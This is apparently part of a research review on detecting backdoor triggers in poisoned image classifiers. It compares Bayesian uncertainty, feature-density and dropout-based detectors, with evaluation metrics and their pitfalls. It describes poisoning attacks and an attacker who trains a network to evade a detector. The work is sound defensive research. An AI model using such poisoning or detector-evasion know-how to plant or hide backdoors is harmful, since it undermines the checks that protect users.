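Researchers usually compare detectors over all thresholds at once. The table ranks three bad and five good inputs by suspicion score. Each row shows the result of flagging that input and every input above it.

| Score | Input | Bad inputs caught | Good inputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.41 | good | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 0% |
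| 0.36 | bad | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 50% |
| 0.30 | bad | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 67% |
| 0.22 | good | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 50% |
| 0.15 | bad | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 60% |
| 0.09 | good | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 50% |
| 0.04 | good | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 43% |
| 0.01 | good | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 38% |

AUROC is the probability that a random bad input scores higher than a random good one. The three bad inputs here score higher than four, four and three of the five good ones. That is 11 of the 15 pairs, so the AUROC is 11/15, or 73%. AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots the share of bad inputs caught against the share of good inputs flagged.

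AUPR is the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flags that are right) against the share of bad inputs caught. One common method averages the precision at each bad input. Here, the average of 50%, 67% and 60% is 59%.

FPR95 is the share of good inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the bad ones. With only three bad inputs, the detector has to catch all three to reach 95%. At that threshold it also flags two of the five good inputs, so FPR95 is 40%.

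A random score has an AUROC of 50%, because a bad input is as likely to rank below a good one as above it. The inputs it flags include bad ones in the same proportion as the test set, so in a large test set with this composition its AUPR would be 37.5%. Replacing each good input with ten copies that have the same score doesn't change the detector, and it leaves AUROC at 73% and FPR95 at 40%. But AUPR falls from 59% to 13%, and a random score's AUPR falls to 5.7%.

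The same effect appears in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). They used an ordinary network's top class probability to detect its errors, treating errors as the positive class.

| Dataset | AUROC | AUPR | AUPR of a random score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 97% | 48% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 43% | 5% |
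| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 87% | 62% | 21% |

The detector's AUPR is highest on CIFAR-100, even though its AUROC is lowest there, because the classifier makes many more errors on that dataset. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) warns of this problem when comparing models with different error rates. AUPR figures are comparable only between test sets with the same share of positives, and this also applies to Subedar and colleagues' figures for backdoored classifiers.

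AUPR depends heavily on which class is treated as positive. On MNIST, Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUPR of 48% with errors as positives and 100% with correct predictions as positives. AUROC doesn't change as long as the score's sign is flipped along with the labels.

The meaning of FPR95 depends on which inputs count as positive. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats OOD inputs as positive, as in the definition above. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats familiar inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of bad inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the good ones. In the small example, accepting all five good inputs also lets in all three bad ones, so FPR95 is 100% under that convention instead of 40%.

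Raina counts OOD images as positive but reports the share of them missed when 5% of familiar images are falsely flagged. For mutual information, that share is 28.6% with digits as the familiar data and fashion images as the unfamiliar data. Raina and Schmah report an FPR95 of 21.5% for the same pair of datasets, using a network trained on 5,000 digits. These two numbers measure different things, so they can't show which detector is better. Raina's detector had the higher AUROC, at 95.8% compared with 93.8% for Raina and Schmah's.

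### How many flags are right

None of these measures directly gives the workload the detector creates in use, which depends on how rare bad inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are bad, and the detector catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 20%. It flags 95 bad inputs and 1,980 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 4.6% of its 2,075 flags are right. On a test set where half the inputs are bad, 83% of the same detector's flags would be right.

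A 20% false positive rate is realistic because it is close to the FPR95 that Raina and Schmah report for fashion images. A detector with an AUROC of 94% can therefore be wrong in more than 19 out of 20 of its flags.

For half the flags to be right, the detector can flag only 95 good inputs, a false-alarm rate of 0.96%.

| False-alarm rate | Good inputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
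| 20% | 1,980 | 4.6% |
| 5% | 495 | 16% |
| 0.96% | 95 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 90% |

The table uses a 95% detection rate in every row, which is optimistic because the detector misses more bad inputs as the threshold rises. If only 60% of bad inputs score above the threshold, the false-alarm rate has to fall to 0.61% for half the flags to be right.

False-alarm rates this low are also hard to set accurately. Bates and colleagues note that a threshold set for a 1% rate using 1,600 clean examples can still produce more than 1.5% false alarms. At 1.5%, the share of flags that are correct falls to 39%, even with 95% detection.

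A defender who scores inputs in batches can control the share of wrong flags directly. This share, averaged over repeated batches, is the false discovery rate. First convert each score into a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of clean scores at least as high}}{n+1}$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values of the m inputs in the batch from smallest to largest, finds the largest j for which the j-th p-value is at most jα/m, and flags the first j inputs. Here α is now the permitted false discovery rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the p-values depend on each other because they all use the same clean set. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below α, on average over clean sets.

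The guarantee does not make a weak score useful, since the procedure may flag nothing. The procedure also needs a large clean set. To flag 105 of 10,000 inputs at a false discovery rate of 10%, their p-values must be at most 0.00105. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so this takes at least 952 clean images.

### After a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to refuse to predict. In the example with a 20% false-alarm rate, this would stop 95 of the 100 bad inputs but also turn away a fifth of ordinary users.

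Sending flagged inputs to a person avoids rejecting good ones, but reviewing 2,075 of them at one minute each takes about 35 hours. If there is time for only 200, the reviewer can check the 200 with the highest scores. A reviewer who sees a digit with a few bright pixels in the corner can label the digit correctly without recognising the pixels as a trigger.

Another option is to pass flagged inputs to a second model that wasn't trained on the same suspect data, such as a small classifier trained only on trusted images. Suppose the main classifier is right on 99% of good inputs and wrong on all bad ones, and the fallback is 92.6% accurate on both, like the network that Raina and Schmah trained on 500 digits. The fallback would then correct 88 of the 95 flagged bad inputs but add 127 errors on the 1,980 flagged good ones. This may still be worthwhile if an attacker's chosen error does more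 harm than an ordinary mistake. A fallback trained on digits doesn't help with images of other things, such as shoes.

Refusal should be measured separately, by the accuracy of the predictions that remain. With the same numbers, the main classifier is 98.0% accurate on all 10,000 inputs. If its errors on good inputs are spread evenly, it is 98.9% accurate on the 7,925 that the detector keeps. Achieving this gain means refusing about a fifth of the predictions, so the accuracy means little unless the share kept is reported with it.

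*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) averages this accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99%, rejecting the most uncertain inputs first. Half of the test inputs are bad. For a classifier that gets every good input right and every bad one wrong, the paper gives averages of 87.5% for a perfect detector, 50% for a random one and 12.5% for the worst possible one.

The two extreme values assume that accuracy changes linearly as rejection increases, but the relationship is curved. If a perfect detector rejects a share r of all inputs, the accuracy on the rest is 0.5/(1 − r) until all the bad inputs are gone. Averaging accuracy over all rejection rates gives 84.7% for a perfect detector and 15.3% for the worst possible one. The lowest averages in the paper's results are about 15%, so those detectors were as bad as they could be, not slightly better as the linear value implies.

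### What a test has to report

A reader needs at least the following to interpret a result:

- The positive class and its share of the test set. Without them, AUPR has no baseline and FPR95 has two possible meanings.
- The number of weight samples. Feng and colleagues used 100. Because fewer samples lower the estimate of mutual information, a threshold set with 500 is too high for a detector that runs with 10.
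- The spread over several training runs. Feng and colleagues give one average accuracy as 60.0 ± 11.8%, which a single run could easily misrepresent. Raina gives single values, so a difference between AUROCs of 98.14% and 98.16% is no reason to prefer one score.
- The result for an ordinary network's confidence on the same inputs. This needs only one forward pass, so a detector that needs hundreds has to beat it clearly.

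The confidence baseline can detect unusual inputs even when the classifier is highly confident about them. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that an MNIST classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Ranking inputs by confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most digits received even higher confidence.

A Bayesian network's mutual information can detect unfamiliar images better or worse than the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction. With 5,000 training images, Raina and Schmah report an AUROC of 93.8% for mutual information on fashion images and 79.3% for the ordinary network's entropy. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and texture images as the unfamiliar data, mutual information reached only 56.4%, while the ordinary network reached 95.9%. For a fair comparison, the ordinary network should also be about as accurate as the Bayesian one. It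 was clearly less accurate with 500 training digits, so some of the Bayesian detector's advantage in that test may come from having a better classifier.

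## The direct test on backdoored image classifiers

In 2019, Subedar and colleagues at Intel Labs tested whether mutual information from a mean-field network separates triggered images from clean ones. Their paper is short and reports one number per setting, with no repeated runs. It is still the most direct evidence on backdoors because it applies the whole method to a poisoned training set.

### The attack and the networks

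The attack follows Gu and colleagues. The trigger is a pattern of four pixels on MNIST and a 4 × 4 square on CIFAR-10. As in the digit example, the attacker's label is the next class, and the last class wraps round to the first. The attacker adds triggered images to the training set without removing any clean ones. Subedar and colleagues varied the share of triggered images from 10% to 50%.

Those shares are far above the roughly 1% that Khaddaj and colleagues consider typical, so the experiment does not test shares small enough that the few poisoned examples might leave the weights uncertain.

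The choice of labels affects what a detector could detect. With a single target class, the network could learto ignore the picture whenever the trigger is present. Here it has to recognise the object and then output the next class, so a blurry cat that is hard to classify without the trigger is still hard to classify with it. Much of the uncertainty about a triggered image should therefore come from the picture, as it does for a clean image.

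The MNIST network had two convolutional layers followed by two dense ones, and the CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-20. Subedar and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the poisoned data, then used MOPED to set the prior and the starting values from those networks' weights. They fitted the Gaussians with Flipout. Each prediction used 40 weight samples, and the suspicion score was mutual information.

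### A rival that models the network's features

The same paper tests a second detector, which needs no distribution over weights. It asks whether an input produces internal activations like those of clean images. Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, describe the method in detail:

1. Train an ordinary network and record the outputs of one of its layers, called features, for a set of reference images.
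2. Shrink the features. Ahuja and colleagues average very large layers by a factor of 4, then keep only the directions that hold 99.5% of the variance.
3. Fit a separate probability density to the features of each class, either one Gaussian or a mixture of several.
4. For a new input, compute the log-likelihood of its features under these densities. A low value is suspicious.

With one Gaussian per class, the log-likelihood of a feature vector f with n entries under class k is

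$$\log p(f \mid k) = -\frac{1}{2}\Big[n\ln 2\pi + \ln\det\Sigma_k + (f-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(f-\mu_k)\Big]$$

where μₖ and Σₖ are the mean and covariance of that class's features. A single feature that lies three standard deviations from its class mean, and is uncorrelated with the others, lowers the log-likelihood by 4.5 compared with a feature at the mean. The class with the highest likelihood can also serve as a prediction in its own right, separate from the network's softmax output.

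Earlier work used one covariance matrix for all classes. Ahuja and colleagues found that this hurts detection most in the inner layers. With digits as the familiar data and fashion images as the unfamiliar data, separate covariances raised the AUROC from 89.0% to 97.5% in the innermost of the three layers they tested, but made almost no difference in the last one. Separate covariances require enough reference images for each class. If a class has fewer images than the features have dimensions, its covariance matrix has no inverse and the formula can't be used. If the held-out set in the backdoor experiment was the usual 10,000 test images, half of it leaves about 500 per class, which is one reason to reduce the number of feature dimensions first.

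Ahuja and colleagues fitted the densities to training images. Subedar and colleagues could not safely do the same, because a poisoned training set contains 3s with the trigger that are labeled "4", and the density for 4 would then cover them. They instead fitted the densities to half of a clean held-out set and kept the other half for testing. The network itself was still trained on poisoned data, but the density method had clean reference data that the Bayesian network never had.

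Clean reference data can be hard to get. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, notes that most defences need validation data without triggers. Without a trusted source, the defender has to pick a clean subset out of the poisoned data. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) found that neither existing automated methods nor human inspection did this precisely enough. A single poisoned example left in that subset could defeat a leading detector.

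Later detectors use the same general idea with a different density. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) also scores how well the features can be reconstructed from a reduced version. *BeniFul* (2024) trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, on clean features from a middle layer and uses the reconstruction error to detect backdoored inputs.

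### The results

In the table, "Ordinary" means a network with a single value per weight, "Features" means the density method, and "Bayesian" means mutual information from the mean-field network. All figures are percentages. The second column shows how often the Bayesian network gave triggered images the attacker's label.

| Dataset and share poisoned | Attack success, Bayesian | AUROC, Ordinary | AUROC, Features | AUROC, Bayesian | AUPR, Ordinary | AUPR, Features | AUPR, Bayesian |
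| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 10% | 99.5 | 83.6 | 99.7 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 99.4 | 97.5 |
| MNIST, 20% | 99.4 | 83.3 | 99.8 | 69.9 | 81.6 | 99.7 | 86.2 |
| MNIST, 30% | 99.5 | 73.4 | >99.9 | 61.9 | 68.3 | 99.9 | 72.9 |
| MNIST, 40% | 99.6 | 57.7 | >99.9 | 55.8 | 54.3 | >99.9 | 58.5 |
| MNIST, 50% | 99.4 | 51.7 | >99.9 | 51.6 | 53.1 | >99.9 | 46.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 88.3 | 54.0 | 95.8 | 58.6 | 40.6 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
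| CIFAR-10, 20% | 89.0 | 71.2 | 85.1 | 55.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 | 82.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 30% | 88.8 | 51.1 | 95.6 | 53.0 | 36.4 | 90.9 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 90.0 | 51.0 | 95.8 | 50.3 | 38.7 | 91.8 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 90.1 | 55.1 | 92.0 | 50.1 | 42.0 | 85.2 | 49.2 |

The Bayesian networks learned the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 they gave the attacker's label to 88 to 90% of triggered images, about as often as they classified clean images correctly. Because the attacker's label depends on the object's true class, this means the trigger worked nearly every time the network recognised the object. The ordinary networks learned the trigger slightly less well, with success rates of 82 to 88%, so averaging over weights gave no protection here.

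The feature method kept an AUROC of at least 85% in every setting. Subedar and colleagues suggest that the features were resilient to the attack, because classifying by likelihood often did not produce the attacker's label. This fits the MNIST results, where likelihood gave the attacker's label to only 7 to 36% of triggered digits. On CIFAR-10 it gave that label to between 64% and 81% of triggered images, so most of their features did move to the class the attacker wanted. The method still worked on CIFAR-10, which is possible because a triggered cat labelled "deer" can have features that fit "deer" better than any other class but are still unusual for a deer.

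### Which inputs were the positives?

Subedar and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian score does better at low poisoning rates and worsens as the network learns more of the poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC started close to chance and fell only from 58.6% to 50.1%. The AUPR fell from 92.2% to 49.2%, which makes the decline look much larger.

A useless score has an AUPR equal to the share of positives. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian AUPRs are 92.2, 82.0, 71.0, 58.9 and 49.2, and 100 minus the poisoning percentage gives 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. This is what a nearly useless score would produce if clean images were the positive class and the test set had the same mix as the training set. The paper doesn't state the positive class or the mix, so this is an inference. (Its description of the Bayesian evaluation does not help, since it names two triggered test sets and no clean one, which is probably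 a slip.)

Part of the inference can be made firmer. Suppose a test set has r negatives for every positive and a detector has an AUROC of A. The arrangement that gives the highest possible AUPR puts a share A of the positives above every negative and the remaining positives below all of them. Precision is then 1 until recall reaches A, and t/(t + r) at each later recall t. Integrating gives

$$\text{AUPR} \le 1 - r\,\ln\frac{1+r}{A+r}$$

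With equal numbers of positives and negatives and the AUROC of 58.6%, the limit is 76.8%, well below the reported 92.2%. A value of 92.2% is possible only if r is at most 0.18, so positives must have made up at least 85% of the test set. The same calculation for MNIST at 10% poisoning gives at least 86%. Both calculations assume only that the two measures come from the same ranking of the same images.

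So the positives were a large majority at 10% poisoning and about half at 50% poisoning on CIFAR-10, where the score was near chance. Those proportions fit clean images but not triggered ones. Assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread, if triggered images had been the positives, at 10% of the test set, the detector's AUPR would have been about 13% instead of 92% on CIFAR-10, and about 42% on MNIST.

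The ordinary network's figures do not fit the same mix. On CIFAR-10 at 30% and 40% poisoning, its AUROC is 51%, close to chance, but its AUPR is 36 to 39% instead of 60 to 70%. That suggests about a third of the test images were positives, whatever the poisoning rate. The feature method's AUROC and AUPR barely change between 10% and 40% poisoning, which also suggests that the mix stayed the same. These two methods may have been scored on clean images from the half of the held-out set that the densities had not used, together with triggered copies of the whole set. That would make exactly one third of the images clean, but this is a guess, and the ordinary network's MNIST figures look more like an even split.

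The AUPRs are not comparable between methods. Subedar and colleagues report that both of their detectors have significantly higher AUPRs than the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 at 30% poisoning, the Bayesian AUPR is nearly double the ordinary one, while the AUROCs are 53.0% and 51.1%. At 20% poisoning, the Bayesian AUPR is also higher, but the ordinary network's AUROC is 16 points higher than the Bayesian one.

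### How well it works at 10%

AUROC does not depend on the mix, so it is the better guide to whether the score works at low rates. The MNIST results give some support to the authors' reading. AUROC rises from 51.6% to 83.2% as the poisoning share falls from 50% to 10%, and it might rise further at 1%. On CIFAR-10, AUROC also rises as the share falls, but by much less.

Converting these AUROCs into detection rates takes an assumption about the shape of the scores. If they are normal with equal spread, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch the following shares of triggered images at 10% poisoning:

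| Dataset | Ordinary | Features | Bayesian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 40% | 99% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7% | 79% | 9% |

Flagging images at random would catch 5%. The CIFAR-10 detector is therefore not quite useless at its best setting, but nobody would deploy it.

The comparison with the ordinary network is worse for the method than these numbers suggest. On MNIST the ordinary network has the higher AUROC at every poisoning rate. The lead is tiny at 10% and 50%, but it is 13.4 points at 20% and 11.5 points at 30%. On CIFAR-10 the Bayesian score leads at 10% and 30%, by 4.7 and 1.9 points, and trails at the other three rates. Whatever makes triggered digits easier to spot at low poisoning rates, an ordinary network picks it up with a single forward pass, and the 40 passes through sampled networks add nothing visible. (The paper doesn't define the ordinary network's score. Its top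 class probability or its entropy would be the natural choice.)

Each figure in the table seems to come from one training run, so small differences are weak evidence. The ordinary network's CIFAR-10 AUROC is 71.2% at 20% poisoning and between 51% and 55% at the other four rates. The feature method, which also starts from an ordinary network, has its worst result at 20%. The trigger worked on only 82.0% of images in the ordinary network at that rate, less often than at any other, so this network may have learned the trigger in an unusual way. Several runs per setting would show how much of this pattern is due to chance.

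### Why the score failed

The paper's explanation, that the Bayesian network learned the triggered images along with the clean ones, is almost certainly right, though incomplete. It follows from the likelihood argument given earlier, and the high attack success confirms that the networks had learned to respond to the trigger. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) later found that, with 10% poisoning, an ordinary network's predictions became about as certain on backdoored samples as on clean ones by the end of training.

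At 50% poisoning, we should expect any score that uses only the training data to fail. Half the images carry the trigger, each half has its own consistent labels, and nothing in the data shows which half is the original. The feature method still works because it also uses clean reference images, which do show this.

MOPED probably makes the problem worse, because it centred the prior on a network that had already learned the backdoor, so the sampled networks are variations on one compromised network. With a prior centred on zero, the sampled networks might disagree more about triggered images, or they might learn the trigger just as firmly. The experiment doesn't show which would happen. A test without MOPED seems feasible, since Krishnan and colleagues showed that MFVI can train a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 without it.

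Another way to make the hypothesis hold is to stop the network from learning rare examples well. The 2020 review describes a defence that trains with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single example can influence the model much. Poisoned examples are rare, so the model underfits them, and their high loss makes them detectable. The defence also suppresses the backdoor. It had been validated only on MNIST, and it is unlikely to help when triggered images make up a tenth or more of the data, because the noise limits the influence of individual examples but not of large groups.

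### The untested remedy

Subedar and colleagues did not try their own proposed remedy, which was to train the Bayesian network on the clean held-out data.

The test may not work. A network trained only on clean digits has never learned that the bright pixels change the label, so its samples may all predict "3" for a 3 with four extra pixels, and mutual information would then be low. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network without a backdoor behaved somewhat like this, since it still classified most triggered signs correctly. The backdoor would show up as a disagreement between the clean network, which predicts "3", and the compromised one, which predicts "4". A defender can compare the two labels without weight uncertainty but needs a second, trusted network.

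MNIST might be a favourable exception, since lighting corner pixels that are black in every clean image could make the sampled networks' predictions differ. In CIFAR-10's colour photographs the corners vary from image to image, so a small square there differs much less from what the weights were fitted to. A fairly easy experiment could show whether either effect is large enough to matter.

A proper test would give both methods the same clean images. The feature method uses a different score and also has extra information, so the table can't show how much each contributes to its advantage. But a defender who has clean images has little reason to wait for that test, because the feature method already uses them successfully and needs one forward pass instead of 40.

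### Replications and later tests

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the experiment or any later test of mean-field weight uncertainty on triggered images. The 2020 review compares 27 backdoor defences, none of which uses this kind of uncertainty. Later papers that measure uncertainty on backdoored data, such as *PSBD* (2024), mostly use dropout instead.

The closest later experiment, in Pan and Mishra's *Backdoor Attacks on Bayesian Neural Networks using Reverse Distribution* (2022), contradicts one part of the result. Pan and Mishra trained networks with Bayes by Backprop and report that standard backdoor attacks succeeded less than 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for ordinary networks. They describe Bayesian networks as inherently immune to such attacks, then construct a new attack that succeeds. Subedar and colleagues found no such immunity.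 The two papers use different networks and mostly different datasets. Pan and Mishra also do not mention starting from ordinary trained weights, which may have made it harder for their networks to learn the trigger, though nobody seems to have checked. They measured whether the attack works, not whether an uncertainty score catches it, and a network that resists a trigger would leave fewer successful attacks for a detector to catch.

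Two related lines of work address different problems. *Deep Learning Poison Data Attack Detection* (Chacon, Silva and Rad, 2019) uses variational inference to decide whether a network was trained on poisoned MNIST data, by comparing the ranges of its parameters in intermediate layers. This could warn an owner that a model is compromised, but it doesn't identify which inputs contain the trigger. Other research studies how to poison Bayesian inference itself. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) tests regression and hierarchical models, but doesn't test images with triggers.

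## Why triggered inputs can look certain

Subedar and colleagues looked for triggered images among the uncertain predictions, but a trigger that the network has learned well should make predictions more certain. A cat can be dark, blurred or half hidden, and it shares fur and ears with other animals. A checkerboard in the corner, by contrast, looks the same in every poisoned image and, if the attacker has a single target class, always comes with the same label. Weight settings that recognise cats in different ways can therefore all give the same prediction for an image with the checkerboard.

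With two classes, the margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the other logit. Suppose the sampled networks give a clean image an average margin of 2 and a triggered image an average margin of 6, because the trigger adds a large amount to the target's logit. If both margins have a standard deviation of 0.5, the mutual information is 0.014 for the clean image and 0.0004 for the triggered one. The triggered image scores nearly 40 times lower even though the networks disagree about its margin just as much.

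The order reverses if the trigger's effect varies widely between networks. With an average margin of 6 but a standard deviation of 2, the triggered image scores 0.022, higher than the clean one. Which case applies depends partly on the number of poisoned examples. Suppose a single weight carries the trigger's effect and has a prior standard deviation of 1. By the balance formula for the fitted variance, the weight's fitted standard deviation is about 0.27 with 5,000 poisoned examples at a margin of 6, but 0.94 with only 50. So at low poisoning rates it is hard to predict whether triggered inputs will look more or less certain than clean ones.

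### Poisoned images under dropout

*PSBD* tested the idea with Monte Carlo dropout in a pilot experiment. The network was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with 10% of the training images triggered and labelled as class 0. The uncertainty score was the standard deviation of the top class's probability over repeated passes.

With the BadNets attack, here a 3 × 3 checkerboard in the corner, predictions were clearly less uncertain for poisoned images than for clean ones, including clean images from the training set. With WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly, predictions for poisoned images were sometimes at least as uncertain as those for clean images. With Adaptive-Blend, which fades a second picture into 1% of the images, average uncertainty was slightly higher for poisoned images than for clean training images.

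The two exceptions, WaNet and Adaptive-Blend, both add training images that carry the trigger but keep their correct label, so the trigger alone doesn't determine the label. WaNet adds two of these images for every poisoned one, and Adaptive-Blend adds one. If WaNet's extra images come evenly from the ten classes, only 40% of the triggered training images are labelled class 0. The network still assigned class 0 to 95.5% of triggered test images, so it must have learned some difference between the poisoned images and the extra ones. That difference is presumably harder to learn than a checkerboard, which would explain the higher uncertainty.

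### Adding enough noise to break clean predictions

Low uncertainty is hard to use as a warning because a well-trained network is also nearly certain about most clean images. If half of all clean images have a mutual information below 0.0004, a triggered image at 0.0004 does not stand out. The main method in *PSBD* avoids this problem by applying so much dropout that most clean predictions change, then looking for predictions that stay the same.

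The network trains without dropout. At test time, dropout layers switch on inside each residual block, and the score is the resulting drop in confidence:

$$\text{score}(x) = p_c(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_c^{(i)}(x)$$

Here c is the class predicted without dropout, p_c(x) is its probability without dropout, and the sum runs over its probabilities in k passes with dropout. A low score is suspicious. For example, a clean image whose confidence falls from 0.95 to an average of 0.15 scores 0.80, while a triggered image whose confidence falls from 0.99 to an average of 0.98 scores 0.01.

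The results depend heavily on the dropout rate, which the defender has to choose without knowing which images are poisoned. To choose it, the defender measures how often dropout changes the predicted class in the training set and in a small set of clean validation images, which need no labels. The defender looks for a rate at which about 80% of the clean validation predictions change and the percentage that change in the training set is furthest below that. Poisoned images lower the training set's percentage because they keep their predicted class. If 80% of clean images change class and no poisoned ones do, 72% of predictions change in a training set with 10% poisoning. For the BadNets network, this procedure gave a dropout rate of 0.7.

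The proposed explanation is that training on poisoned data biases the network's neurons towards the target class, and that heavy dropout removes most of an image's features, so the bias determines the prediction. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. Nearly all the clean images that changed class moved to class 0, the target, and the last layer's features for a clean image and its triggered copy became almost identical under dropout. In a network trained without poison, about 60% of the clean training images that changed class moved to class 3 instead. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, most clean images moved to classes other than the target. The detector still worked there, so the full explanation must be more complicated.

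If dropout pushes clean images towards the target class, clean images that already belong to that class have no reason to change. They would look like poisoned ones. Under BadNets on CIFAR-10, the detector wrongly flagged 10.4% of clean images, and class 0 makes up about a tenth of that dataset. *PSBD* gives no breakdown by class, but a defender should check one before deleting the flagged images, since deletion could remove most of the honest examples of a class. (The same explanation cannot account for the higher false-alarm rates on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes.)

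### How many poisoned images it finds

The threshold is the 25th percentile of the scores on clean validation images, and training images that score below it count as poisoned. The rates in the table are averages over seven attacks. Six of them poisoned 10% of the data, and Adaptive-Blend poisoned 1% or 2%.

| Dataset | Poisoned images caught | Clean training images flagged | Lowest detection rate for any attack |
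| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 13.6% | 98.2% |
| GTSRB | 95.5% | 19.2% | 89.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9% | 12.1% | 83.9% |

These results are strong, particularly because they include the two attacks on which plain dropout uncertainty failed. STRIP, an older detector, blends each image with clean images and flags the image if the prediction stays stable. On CIFAR-10, it caught every BadNets image but only 5.0% of WaNet images and 1.4% of Adaptive-Blend images.

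The share of flagged images that are actually poisoned varies much more than the detection rate. With BadNets at 10% poisoning, CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 poisoned and 45,000 clean images. The detector flags all the poisoned images and about 4,700 clean ones, so just over half of the flags are right. With Adaptive-Blend at 1%, it flags 491 poisoned images and about 9,100 clean ones, so only 5% of the flags are right. Discarding a fifth of the training set may be acceptable to someone who suspects an attack, but it would be a lot to lose as a routine precaution.

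When the other six attacks poisoned 5% of the data instead of 10%, the average detection rates were 97.3%, 93.7% and 93.9% on the three datasets. Individual attacks became harder to catch. For instance, the detection rate for Blend, which fades a cartoon cat into the image, fell from 100% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10. *PSBD* suggests this is because fewer poisoned examples create a weaker bias in the network. *PSBD* tested only Adaptive-Blend at rates below 5%, so how well it detects the other attacks at lower rates is unknown.

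### Attackers who know about the detector

An appendix to *PSBD* tests an attacker who knows the method and controls training. The attacker adds the detector's score to the training loss to make clean images score as low as triggered ones. On CIFAR-10, across three settings of the added term, the detector caught 96.7% to 100% of the poisoned images and flagged 11.4% to 15.7% of the clean ones. The added term did change the network, but the procedure for choosing the dropout rate then selected 0.8 instead of 0.7.

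This is a fairly weak test. The added term entered the loss only once every 50 training steps, to keep training effective, and an attacker who applied it more often might do better. The scenario also contradicts the method's assumption that the defender runs the training. WaNet and Adaptive-Blend provide better evidence about attackers who can only supply data. Both attacks include extra, correctly labelled images to weaken the link between trigger and label. The detector caught between 89.9% and 100% of their poisoned images, depending on the dataset, but neither attack was designed to defeat this score.

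According to the appendix on limitations, the method rests on experiments with little theory behind them. The experiments used ResNet-18, with some checks on a VGG network. It is still unknown whether the effect appears in vision transformers or on larger datasets.

### What carries over to mean-field sampling

The general mechanism should carry over to MFVI, because it depends only on how strongly the trigger predicts its label. The success of PSBD's score is harder to reproduce, because PSBD uses dropout to damage a finished network that never trained with such noise. MFVI fits its noise during training, and a set of sampled networks that misclassified 80% of clean images would have a very low ELBO. Ordinary mean-field samples therefore agree on most clean images as well as on triggered ones, so a detector has very little difference in agreement to use.

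One could imitate the method by multiplying every fitted standard deviation by the same factor until about 80% of clean validation predictions change. The result might still differ, because dropout removes activations regardless of how well the data constrained the weights behind them, while scaled mean-field noise is largest for the weights that the data constrained least. Once the network predicts the attacker's label with high confidence, further poisoned examples add very little curvature to the loss. The weights that detect the trigger could therefore have wide distributions, and the extra noise might change triggered predictions before clean ones. A defender would need to test the scaled noise on a known trigger before relying on it.

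The attacker's choice of labels also limits the comparison. All the attacks in *PSBD* have one target class, so the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. In the experiment by Subedar and colleagues, the target was the class after the true one, so the network still had to recognise the object. If heavy noise destroys the features of a cat in a triggered image, the network can no longer determine which class comes next, so triggered predictions should change about as easily as clean ones.

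The published results include AUROCs but not average mean-field scores for clean and triggered images, so they don't show which group had higher mutual information. If clean images were the positive class, as the AUPRs suggest, an AUROC above 50% could mean that they had either lower or higher mutual information, depending on whether the calculation flipped the score's sign. This hardly matters on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC was close to chance, but the average scores would be useful for MNIST at 10% poisoning, where it was 83.2%.

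### From training images to live inputs

*PSBD* screens the training set, whereas a detector in use has to judge new inputs, where the same threshold would raise more false alarms. The threshold is set so that 25% of clean validation images fall below it, so it would flag about 25% of new clean inputs. It flags only 12% to 19% of clean training images, probably because the network is more confident about images it has trained on, so its confidence can drop further when dropout is switched on.

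Suppose 100 of 10,000 live inputs carry the trigger and the detector catches 99 of them. It would also flag about 2,475 of the 9,900 clean inputs, so fewer than 4% of the flagged inputs would carry the trigger. The score's average AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 96.7%, which leaves some room for a stricter threshold. Fresh triggered images probably score as low as the poisoned images the network trained on, since the attack had a high success rate on test images, but this is also untested.

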